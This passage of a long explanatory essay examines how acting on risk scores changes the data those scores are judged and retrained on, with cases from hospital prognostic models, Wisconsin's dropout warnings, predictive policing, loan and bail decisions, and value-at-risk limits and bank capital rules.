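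A score that passes both checks has therefore made no difference to patients. The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both recommend monitoring medical AI after deployment, and van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the agencies' guidance concentrates on predictive performance. This is a problem because, under the theorem's assumptions, a score that had helped patients would fail a calibration check, while one that had made no difference would pass.

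The bank's 20% default score was wrong before the bank used it and became accurate only after the bank charged 20% interest, so this case is not a counterexample.

Retraining can hide the problem from calibration checks. If the cancer centre retrains the model on its new records, the model will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is now correct, and will be performatively stable. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warned of this in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, using the example of cancer patients who receive palliative instead of curative treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome.

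*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence in a hypothetical hospital. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital denies ECMO to such patients and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital could not learn this from its own records.

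The calibration theorem also has a gap, because its proof relies on each score belonging to only one kind of patient. Real scores combine many features, and patients with the same score can respond differently to a treatment. Suppose 200 patients have a 30% risk of death, and a new treatment lowers the risk to 20% for half and raises it to 40% for the other half. The score is still calibrated, since 60 of the 200 die either way, but the treatment has caused about ten deaths and prevented about ten others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave features with more than two values to future work, along with harm to groups that the model's features don't identify.

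### Scores that look worse because they worked

When a doctor acts on a warning and prevents the outcome, the warning looks like a false alarm. Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh discussed this problem in their 2019 paper *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. In the same issue of the journal, Matthew Sperrin and colleagues argued that avoiding the problem requires explicit causal reasoning.

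Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a score that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level. The hospital's records then show a high-risk patient who never developed dangerously low blood pressure.

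Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have an episode of low blood pressure if no one acted on the score. The score's AUC would be 0.66. If early treatment cuts the high-risk group's episodes to 12, the AUC drops to 0.53, barely better than guessing, even though the score helped to prevent 18 of the 40 episodes. If the treatment works better still and only 5 high-risk patients have an episode, the AUC is 0.41, and the score seems to rank patients backwards.

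If a hospital withdrew the score because it performed poorly, the 18 episodes would occur again. Retraining the model could have the same result, as it did for the bank that withdrew its help after a year without defaults. The new model would estimate the two groups' risks at 12% and 10%, so doctors who treated only patients with a risk above 20% would treat no one.

A low AUC after deployment is poor evidence that a score is working, since a bad score also has a low AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful prevention could explain the low accuracy reported in studies such as Andrew Wong and others' 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis score, but they don't show that it does.

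Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. Prevention might explain a fall in accuracy if clinicians followed the warnings closely, but it can't explain much of the fall if they mostly ignored them. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect a model's later performance, so few have to address the question.

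### Retraining on prevented deaths

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect with a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They altered the records to reflect what might have happened if doctors had acted on a model's warnings. When a model correctly predicted a death, the simulation sometimes changed the outcome to survival but left the patient's alarming test results in place. A model trained on these records would underestimate the danger of such results.

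In the first scenario, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten consecutive periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, deployed it in the next, and then retrained it. They set the cut-off so that the model would catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Their 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, reports that even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, a single retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. The model would then raise false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors, up from 56. The 9% to 39% loss of specificity given in the published abstract is relative, not in percentage points.

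The loss partly reflects prevented deaths that made correct warnings look wrong, because the researchers evaluated each model on the altered records. They also assumed that 1% of patients correctly predicted to survive would die instead because staff neglected them. If 10% of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, a model with the original accuracy would correctly predict 90 deaths, and preventing 5% of them, the lowest setting, would save four or five people. The model would also correctly predict that 396 patients would survive, of whom about four would die of neglect. At this setting, neglect may therefore have changed almost as many records as successful treatment did, and some of the drop may have little to do with the model's success.

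In the second scenario, a hospital deploys a model that predicts acute kidney injury and later builds another to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death, so the first model changes the second one's training data. In the New York records, 404 of 1,074 deaths came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. The simulation changed 18 of these deaths to survivals when 5% of correct kidney warnings worked, and 185 when half did. The mortality model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the 5% rate and 0.54 at the 50% rate. Its developers could easily miss the cause, because ordinary patient records don't show when a model's warning prompted treatment.

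When a simulated hospital used the two models at the same time, each reduced the other's "effective accuracy" by 1% to 28%. The simulation counted a prediction as invalid once staff had acted on the other model, because the patient's condition had changed, even if the prediction would still have come true. The result therefore depends heavily on how often staff act.

In the first two scenarios, the researchers tried adding a feature that recorded whether staff had acted on a patient's prediction, or removing the patients for whom staff had acted. Neither remedy fully restored performance, and in the second scenario neither helped noticeably when interventions were often effective. Vaid still recommends, in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, that hospitals keep track of patients affected by a model's predictions. Without such a record, later researchers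 can't even try to correct for the model's influence.

Retraining can help a model stay accurate. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* describes a five-year simulation of a model that predicts which children will need admission to hospital. Without retraining, its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838, and calibration improved. The simulation replayed past records, which the model's predictions presumably had not affected, so retraining only had to keep up with outside changes, whereas Vaid and colleagues simulated changes caused by the model itself.

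### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools provide some of the best real-world evidence on whether acting on a score changes the outcome. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14) would graduate from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

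The system used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income, race and school size. It labelled pupils "high risk" if their predicted chance of graduating was more than about three percentage points below a cut-off of 78.5%, "low risk" if it was more than three points above, and "moderate risk" in between. About 11% of pupils received the high-risk label each year, and the department advised schools to attend to them first. The label was supposed to be self-defeating, since receiving it should have made a pupil more likely to graduate.

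The department also retrained the models every year, though with a long delay because it had to wait for pupils to finish school. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 learned from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores are available from 2013–14 onwards, so at least three of those five year groups had already been scored. The training data therefore included the effects of any help the warnings had brought them.

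The scores ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 across four year groups with about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. But the scores were consistently too low. For example, about 80% of White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated.

This is consistent with success but does not establish it. The calibration theorem implies that a helpful score should lose its calibration, and more pupils graduated than the scores predicted. The AUC was also lower than the 0.86 estimated in 2015. A falling AUC would be a benefit under the bottom row of the table if schools had previously given no one extra help.

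None of this shows that the warnings worked. The theorem applies only to a score that was initially calibrated, and a score can lose its calibration for reasons unrelated to its use. Schools were also presumably helping some struggling pupils before 2012, so the earlier policy wasn't uniform.

Perdomo and colleagues therefore estimated the effect directly, using regression discontinuity. Two pupils just either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk have almost the same predicted chance of graduating, but only one gets the high-risk label. The researchers took pupils within one percentage point of the boundary, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the boundary. They included only the school districts that had logged in to the system at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total.

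Moving a pupil from the moderate-risk to the high-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Moving a pupil from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An increase of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the comparisons involved only 1,888 and 2,746 pupils, and the results are compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a small harm.

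The upper end of the first interval, about 12 points, is much smaller than the 45-point gap between the score and the graduation rate of the White pupils described above. Unless the warnings helped pupils with very low scores much more than those near the boundary, most of that gap must have another cause. The calibration failure is therefore weak evidence that the system helped.

The method measures the label's effect only on pupils near a boundary. It could also overstate the system's benefit, because a counsellor with limited time might help a pupil just inside the high-risk group at the expense of one just outside it. Perdomo and colleagues also ran a broader test of whether a pupil's score helped to predict graduation after accounting for the features used to calculate it. The result was again inconclusive.

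Nobody knows what kind of help the labels brought, either. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically collect data on what the schools did. In one randomised trial of a similar system, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. A second trial, which ran for two years in 41 schools, led to similar conclusions.

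A warning might also harm pupils by discouraging them or lowering their teachers' expectations, which would make it self-fulfilling. Former pupils raised this concern in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee and Waukesha, thought that listing children as high risk meant not giving them a chance. Interviews can't show how common such harm was. The estimates near the boundaries combine any such harm with the benefit of extra help, so a small net effect could result from larger harms and benefits that offset each other.

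White and non-White pupils who were equally likely to graduate also received different scores. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of around 35% and non-White pupils had scores closer to 60%. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

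More accurate scores might not have helped much. The researchers trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes and local incomes. Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the simpler model. The full model was therefore better at finding pupils who would drop out, but if extra help raised every listed pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, either list would lead to the same number of additional graduates. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which the Wisconsin data cannot show. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to raising graduation rates is finding help that reliably works, since schools can already identify the pupils who need it.

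## When the score decides what gets recorded: policing and lending

Wisconsin's education department could eventually check whether a pupil had graduated, whatever the pupil's score. Police forces have no equivalent record of crime. They know about the offences that residents report and those that officers find, and officers mostly find offences in the places they are sent. If a risk score determines where officers go, it therefore also determines much of what they find.

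This is selective observation, and it can happen without any change in the amount of crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month. Officers spend 80% of their time in the first and 20% in the second, and they notice one in ten of the offences committed while they are there. They will record eight offences in the first neighbourhood and two in the second, so the first will appear to have four times as much crime. An anonymous survey of drug use would show no difference between the neighbourhoods, whereas it would show a real difference if the score were self-fulfilling, like the bank's.

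### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the police record as an urn of coloured balls. A single officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds one red ball for each past incident in A and one black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. An area with 60% of the balls therefore gets about 60% of the visits, although the goal is to match visits to each area's share of crime.

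Under assumptions favorable to the police, officers who visit an area find crime at its true rate, so any error comes from the choice of where to look.

Suppose first that the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either area. If A has 70% of the balls, it gets 70% of the visits and, on average, 70% of the new balls, so nothing pulls its share back towards 50%. The share eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. (Formally, the level is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls.) If the record is short and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If a long record of unequal patrols means the urn starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, A will almost always end up with between 55% and 65% of the visits, however many years the officer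 works.

Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, so B should get 52.4% of the visits. If the urn starts half red and half black, B gets the correct 52.4% of the first new balls. But adding these balls makes the officer visit B more often. The officer also finds more crime per visit there, so B gets more than 52.4% of the next balls. B's share of the visits can settle only at 0% or 100%, and Ensign and colleagues prove that all the visits eventually go to B.

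With a difference this small, the shift takes a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and follows its average drift, B's share reaches 75% after about 18 million recorded incidents in B, which would take the officer around 600,000 years. The process is faster if crime rates differ more, or if the police discard old records so that recent patrols make up more of the data. The result for equal crime rates may matter more in practice, because the error is there from the first day and never goes away.

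### Residents' reports and the correction

Most police records also include crimes that residents report, and these come from both areas wherever the officer is. In the example, if reports and discoveries have equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate, B ends up with 53.6% of the visits, close to the correct 52.4%. The reports keep adding balls in the right proportion, which stops the patrols from concentrating more and more in one area. The remaining error comes from the discoveries, which still depend on where the officer went.

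Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports from the public can't entirely remove the error, but in this case they remove almost all of it. How well they work depends on how much of the record they supply and on whether people in different areas are equally willing to call the police.

The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that police discover. If police make 90% of their visits to A, they would expect about 90% of their discoveries to come from A even if the two areas were identical. An analyst therefore keeps each crime discovered in A with a 10% probability and each one discovered in B with a 90% probability. Suppose police make 1,000 visits and the crime rate is 10% in both areas. They discover about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the analyst keeps about nine from each. If B's rate were 11%, the analyst would keep about 9.9 from B, which matches the ratio between the two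 crime rates.

Residents' reports don't need this discount, because they don't depend on the patrols. A police force can filter its data before entering them into the prediction software, so it doesn't need access to the vendor's code. Survey statisticians have long used a related method, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

The correction discards 82 of the 100 discoveries in the example, which makes the estimates noisier, and it can't recover anything about an area that no officer visits. It also adjusts only for where officers go. If officers in A search people they would leave alone in B, they will discover more crime per visit in A, and the corrected record will still contain that bias. Ensign and colleagues accept that their remedy may fail if the crimes that police discover and residents report don't reflect true crime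 rates.

### Oakland's drug records

The best-known simulation of the problem is in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, so each one temporarily raises the predicted risk of more crimes nearby. For comparison, Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use across the city by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics.

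Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. If the police had followed the algorithm every day in 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The algorithm reproduced a distortion that was already in the record, without any feedback loop.

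Lum and Isaac then simulated a feedback loop by adding 20% to the number of recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police and using the new totals in later predictions. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would be in the places it had already targeted. The 20% increase was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm would respond if patrols produced extra records, but it isn't evidence that they do.

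Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and their estimated rates of drug use were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first region warranted 56.7% of the patrols. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the first region's share of patrols moved towards 100%. They also compared the first region with one that had only seven recorded incidents. Drug use there was almost two-thirds as common, but all the patrols again went to the first region.

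When they gave residents' reports and discoveries equal weight, the error was smaller. Their formula puts the first region's final share at about 60%, compared with about 78% if reports had only a tenth of the weight. With the correction, the simulated patrols settled around the right level.

The 100% figure comes from the urn model, not PredPol's software. When Ensign and colleagues ran the PredPol algorithm for a simulated year, its predictions fluctuated wildly from run to run and didn't settle at the right level. With the filtered data, the predictions fluctuated around the right level.

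In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it deliberately did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good reply for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report themselves. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered a related objection by explaining that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But a drug offence rarely has a victim who calls the police, so it tends to enter those reports because an officer found it, which makes Oakland's drug records close to a worst case for selective observation.

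### The Los Angeles trial

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues tested the algorithm on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and three others were on its board of advisors. For each shift, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked 20 squares, each 150 metres across, to predict where burglaries, car thefts or thefts from vehicles would occur. A random draw decided which map the officers received that day. They were told to spend spare time in the marked squares and did not know that there were two kinds of map.

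Over 510 days, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's squares was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, a reduction of 7.4%. The estimate for the analysts' squares was less than half as large and not statistically significant. In a later paper, some of the same researchers acknowledge that the data are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

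The 7.4% is also weaker evidence than the word "randomized" suggests, because only the choice of map was randomized, not how long officers spent in the squares. Officers patrolled the squares when they weren't answering calls, so they probably had less time to patrol on days with more crime. More patrol could therefore coincide with less crime even if the patrols prevented none.

The trial also measured how patrols affected the algorithm's accuracy. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of crimes (46 of 986) fell inside the algorithm's squares on days when officers used the analyst's map, compared with 3.9% (38 of 981) on days when they used the algorithm's map. Mohler and colleagues had expected a fall, because patrols should prevent some of the predicted crimes. That would make the score self-defeating, the opposite of what happens in the urn. But a difference this small could easily be chance.

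None of this tests the urn model's main prediction. The algorithm retrained every day on the previous 365 days of crime reports, so a loop was possible. But each division switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, and both added to the same records. Any gradual increase in distortion in those records would have affected both kinds of day and cancelled out of the comparison. A test of a long-run loop would need to keep some divisions on the algorithm and others off it for years, with an independent measure of crime.

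In the Southwest division, the algorithm marked an average of 62% of its squares again 30 days later, compared with 3% for the analyst. The algorithm may have found places with lasting crime problems, or the patrols it prompted may have kept those places in the data. Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to future models, which would help to separate these explanations.

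### Who was arrested

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler re-examined the Los Angeles trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) to see whether the algorithm had changed who was arrested. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions or inside the marked squares.

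The study compares the algorithm only with the analysts. If the analysts' maps had sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would have passed the test. Brantingham and colleagues say that their study cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods. They also lacked adequate data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest.

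The arrest data are more informative about feedback. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's squares as inside the analysts', although total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's squares. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions, and in the third they were lower in the algorithm's squares (8.5% versus 14.9%).

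Even if that explanation is right, a model trained on arrests would have received twice as many records from the squares it had selected. The Los Angeles algorithm avoided this because it was trained on reported burglaries and thefts. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a police force uses arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

### Chicago's list

In March 2013, Chicago's police department put 426 people on its Strategic Subject List because a model rated them at high risk of gun violence. The first version of the model counted a person's arrests alongside people who later became homicide victims, as well as links one step further away. Lum and Isaac describe how a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list with no violent criminal record, to warn him not to commit any more crimes.

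In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first year. The department had refused to choose people for the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were 39% more likely to have some interaction with the police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

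This could mean that the list made people more violent, but Saunders and colleagues think it more likely that police used it to find suspects. Department staff told them that officers looked at people on the list after a shooting. If so, the list changed who was arrested without changing who fired a gun, which is selective observation. However, there were only nine shooting arrests in the listed group and five in the matched group, and the shooting's date was known for only five of the nine. Extra contact with police also didn't explain the difference.

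The study followed one version of the list for a year, so it covers at most the part of a feedback loop in which a score changes the police record. It did not test whether those arrests raised anyone's later score, but they could have, because the model used joint arrests as its input. The developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" includes being arrested for a shooting, the list may have raised that percentage by making the people on it more likely to be arrested.

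### Use and regulation up to 2026

Chicago stopped using its list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, but other forms of predictive policing have continued. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from July 2026, reports mixed results but calls careful use of the tools promising. In a 2014 field experiment cited by Saunders and colleagues, predicting high-risk blocks reduced property crime no more than ordinary hot-spot maps did. In Britain, SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists predicting crime hot spots among the current uses and trials of AI in policing.

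In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into the US Border Patrol. The investigation found that the agency's predictive units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. If police search only the drivers a model selects, they will find contraband only among those drivers, and a model trained on the results will have no data on other drivers.

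The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover predictions about places, or systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban therefore does not cover place-based software like PredPol's, in which researchers have studied the feedback loop most closely.

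Systems that score individuals but fall outside the ban generally count as "high-risk" under the Act. If such a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has postponed this duty and the other rules for this group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The group also includes systems that score people's creditworthiness.

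### Applicants who never get a loan

The problem is more complete for lenders than for police, who may still hear from residents of an area they never patrol. A bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it rejects would have repaid the loan. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and the bank's decision determines which applicants have one.

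Police collect the most data where the risk score is high, so a high score can generate records that seem to confirm it, whereas a bank collects no repayment data on applicants it rejects for high scores and so can't discover that those scores were wrong. If a bank underestimates a group's risk, it will approve them, see them default and correct the score, but if it overestimates their risk, it will reject them and never find out. Over time, the remaining errors will tend to be those that exclude people who would have repaid.

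The records can mislead a bank even about groups that it sometimes approves. Suppose 100 applicants have irregular incomes, and a loan officer interviews them all and approves the 40 who seem most reliable. Four of those 40 default, and 18 of the 60 rejected applicants would have defaulted if they had received loans. The default rate for the whole group would have been 22%, but the bank's records show 10%. A model trained on those records gives every applicant with an irregular income a 10% risk of default, because it has no data on what the officer noticed in the interviews. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and approves all 100, it will expect 10 defaults and get 22.

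### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Banks have tried to fill the gap with reject inference, in which they estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid and add those estimates to the training data. The simplest method trains a model on approved applicants and uses it to predict outcomes for the rejected ones. In the example, it would predict that 10% of the 60 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The estimated default rate for the whole group would still be 10%, so the added data would give the bank no new information.

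Another method assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than approved applicants with the same features. If the bank assumes that they are twice as risky, its estimate for the group rises to 16%. If it assumes that they are three times as risky, the estimate is 22%, which is correct. But the bank's records don't show whether to multiply by one, two or three. In *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993), the statisticians David Hand and William Henley made the general point that reject inference is unreliable without extra information or an assumption that the bank can't check on its own data.

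The size of the error depends on how selective the bank has been. In 2003, John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas studied data from a lender that had accepted almost every applicant. A model trained only on the applicants the lender would normally have accepted was almost as accurate as one trained on all of them. Models trained on narrower, lower-risk groups were less accurate across all applicants. A selective bank can test such models only on similarly low-risk applicants, and those tests could greatly overstate how well the models would work on all applicants.

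A bank can sometimes learn from a credit bureau whether applicants it rejected repaid loans from other lenders. This is less useful if lenders rely on similar scores. A bank could also approve a few high-risk applicants at random, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

### Using disagreements between judges

Courts face the same problem when they set bail, because they learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if they release that person. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this using data from New York City, where cases were assigned to judges almost at random and some judges released far more defendants than others.

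Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss their court dates. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 104 miss theirs. To compare a risk score with the strict judge, researchers use the score to pick the 100 riskiest of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released. If 45 of those 100 missed their court dates, jailing all 100 would have left 800 released defendants, of whom 90 missed their dates, 14 fewer than under the strict judge. The researchers can observe all of these outcomes because the lenient judge released everyone in the calculation.

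Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm did better than the stricter judges in comparisons of this kind. They also estimated that it could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. These estimates are less certain because the researchers had to infer what some jailed defendants would have done from the behavior of released defendants with similar records. This is a form of reject inference, though the researchers checked how much their results depended on it.

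The method can show what would happen if a court jailed some of the people whom lenient judges released, but not what would happen if it released people whom even those judges jailed, because there are no outcomes for them. The method also requires that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

A bank could use the same method if it assigned applicants at random to loan officers who differed in strictness. Many banks have instead replaced officers' judgement with a single score and cut-off. This treats applicants more consistently, but it removes the disagreements between officers that would have let the bank check its rejections.

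## Credit cycles and market crashes: when many users act on similar risk measures

A bank that stops lending to risky firms does little harm to the wider economy if other banks keep lending. But a recession can raise borrowers' risk scores at every bank at once. If the banks all cut lending, firms lose access to credit just as their sales are falling. Some of them default, the scores rise again, and this procyclicality makes the recession worse.

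A bank can't detect such a loop by studying its own decisions, because the damage comes from many institutions reacting in the same way to the same shock. The bank's effect on the economy may be close to zero, and its scores may be accurate every year.

### Value-at-risk and forced selling

Trading firms often limit their positions using value-at-risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on a bad day. A firm should lose more than its 99% one-day value-at-risk on only one trading day in 100. If daily returns follow a normal distribution centred on zero, this value-at-risk is 2.33 times the volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns) times the size of the position.

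Suppose a firm has equity (its owners' money) of 10 and must keep its value-at-risk within that amount. When volatility is 2%, it can hold a position of about 215. If volatility rises to 3%, its limit falls to 143, and it has to sell a third of its holdings. It may have to sell more, because volatility often rises when prices are falling. A 1% fall in prices would cost the firm 2.1, reducing its equity to 7.9 and its limit to 112.

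One firm's sales have little effect on a large market, but other firms with similar limits will measure the same rise in volatility and sell too. Their sales raise volatility further, because firms with lower limits have less room to buy what others are selling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that volatility rises by 0.15 percentage points for every 10% of their original holdings that firms sell. A firm that owns 1% of the market would add only 0.005 points by selling a third of its holdings, but if every firm does the same, volatility rises by 0.5 points and all their limits fall again. The table ignores losses from falling prices.

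| Volatility that firms measure | Position each firm may hold | Share of original holdings sold so far | Volatility after the sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.00% | 143 | 33% | 3.50% |
| 3.50% | 123 | 43% | 3.64% |
| 3.64% | 118 | 45% | 3.68% |
| 3.69% | 116 | 46% | 3.69% |

Outside news raised volatility by one percentage point, and the firms' own selling added almost 0.7 points more. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) calls the second increase endogenous risk, because it comes from the actions of market participants. The paper describes equilibrium risk as a fixed point, where the risk that firms perceive equals the risk that their reactions produce. At 3.69% volatility, every firm's measure is correct, so a supervisor who checked it against later losses would have no reason to suspect that the limits had made the market more volatile.

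The same limits encourage buying when markets are calm. If volatility falls to 1%, the firm can hold 429, and purchases by many such firms may push prices up. If volatility then returns to 2%, they all have to sell half their holdings.

In simulations of a model economy for *Asset price dynamics with value-at-risk constrained traders*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand found that widespread use of value-at-risk limits made price falls deeper and longer and increased volatility. Their *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* treats the financial crisis of 2007–9 as a "live laboratory" for such episodes, but nobody can rerun the crisis without the limits to see how much they contributed.

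### Capital rules and bank lending

Economists have better evidence on lending, because a change in German banking rules created something close to an experiment. Regulators require banks to fund part of each loan with their own capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. Under the traditional approach, this capital charge is fixed for company loans. The international Basel II rules let banks instead calculate it from their own risk models, so a loan to a riskier company needs more capital.

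Suppose a bank has capital of 8 and an average capital charge of 8%, so it can lend 100. If a recession worsens its borrowers' ratings and the average charge rises to 8.5%, it can lend only 94. If it has also lost 0.5 on bad loans, it can lend only 88. It could raise new capital instead, but this is hard in a recession.

*Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2016) measured the effect after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. German banks were then moving to model-based capital charges one loan portfolio at a time, so many companies had one loan with a model-based charge and another, from a different bank, with a fixed charge. The recession affected a company's need for credit from both banks, but it raised the capital charge only on the loan with the model-based charge.

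Capital charges on the model-based loans rose by about 0.5 percentage points, a large increase when the basic requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets. Banks cut these loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than they cut fixed-charge loans to the same company. The researchers also compared loans within the same bank, so a bank's general troubles after the crisis can't easily explain the difference.

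The result is unlikely to be due to a link between the order in which a bank moved its portfolios to the new system and its later cuts. According to an earlier version of the study, *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2013), banks had agreed the order with the regulator in 2006 and could not change it in response to the crisis. The earlier version also found larger cuts at banks with less capital, as one would expect if the capital rules were responsible.

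The published study found an even stronger effect on companies' total borrowing than on individual loans, so companies did not simply borrow the missing money elsewhere. The earlier version found only weak evidence that affected companies paid more for credit. Banks therefore seem to have responded mainly by lending less, unlike the bank that charged 20% interest.

The study shows that higher risk estimates reduced lending during a real crisis. It doesn't measure how many companies defaulted because they lost credit, and those defaults would be needed to complete the loop back to the risk models.

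### Two accurate ratings for one company

Banks keep their internal ratings private, but agencies such as Moody's publish ratings that many lenders use at once. Some loan contracts include rating triggers, which raise the borrower's interest rate or impose other penalties if its rating falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported having such triggers.

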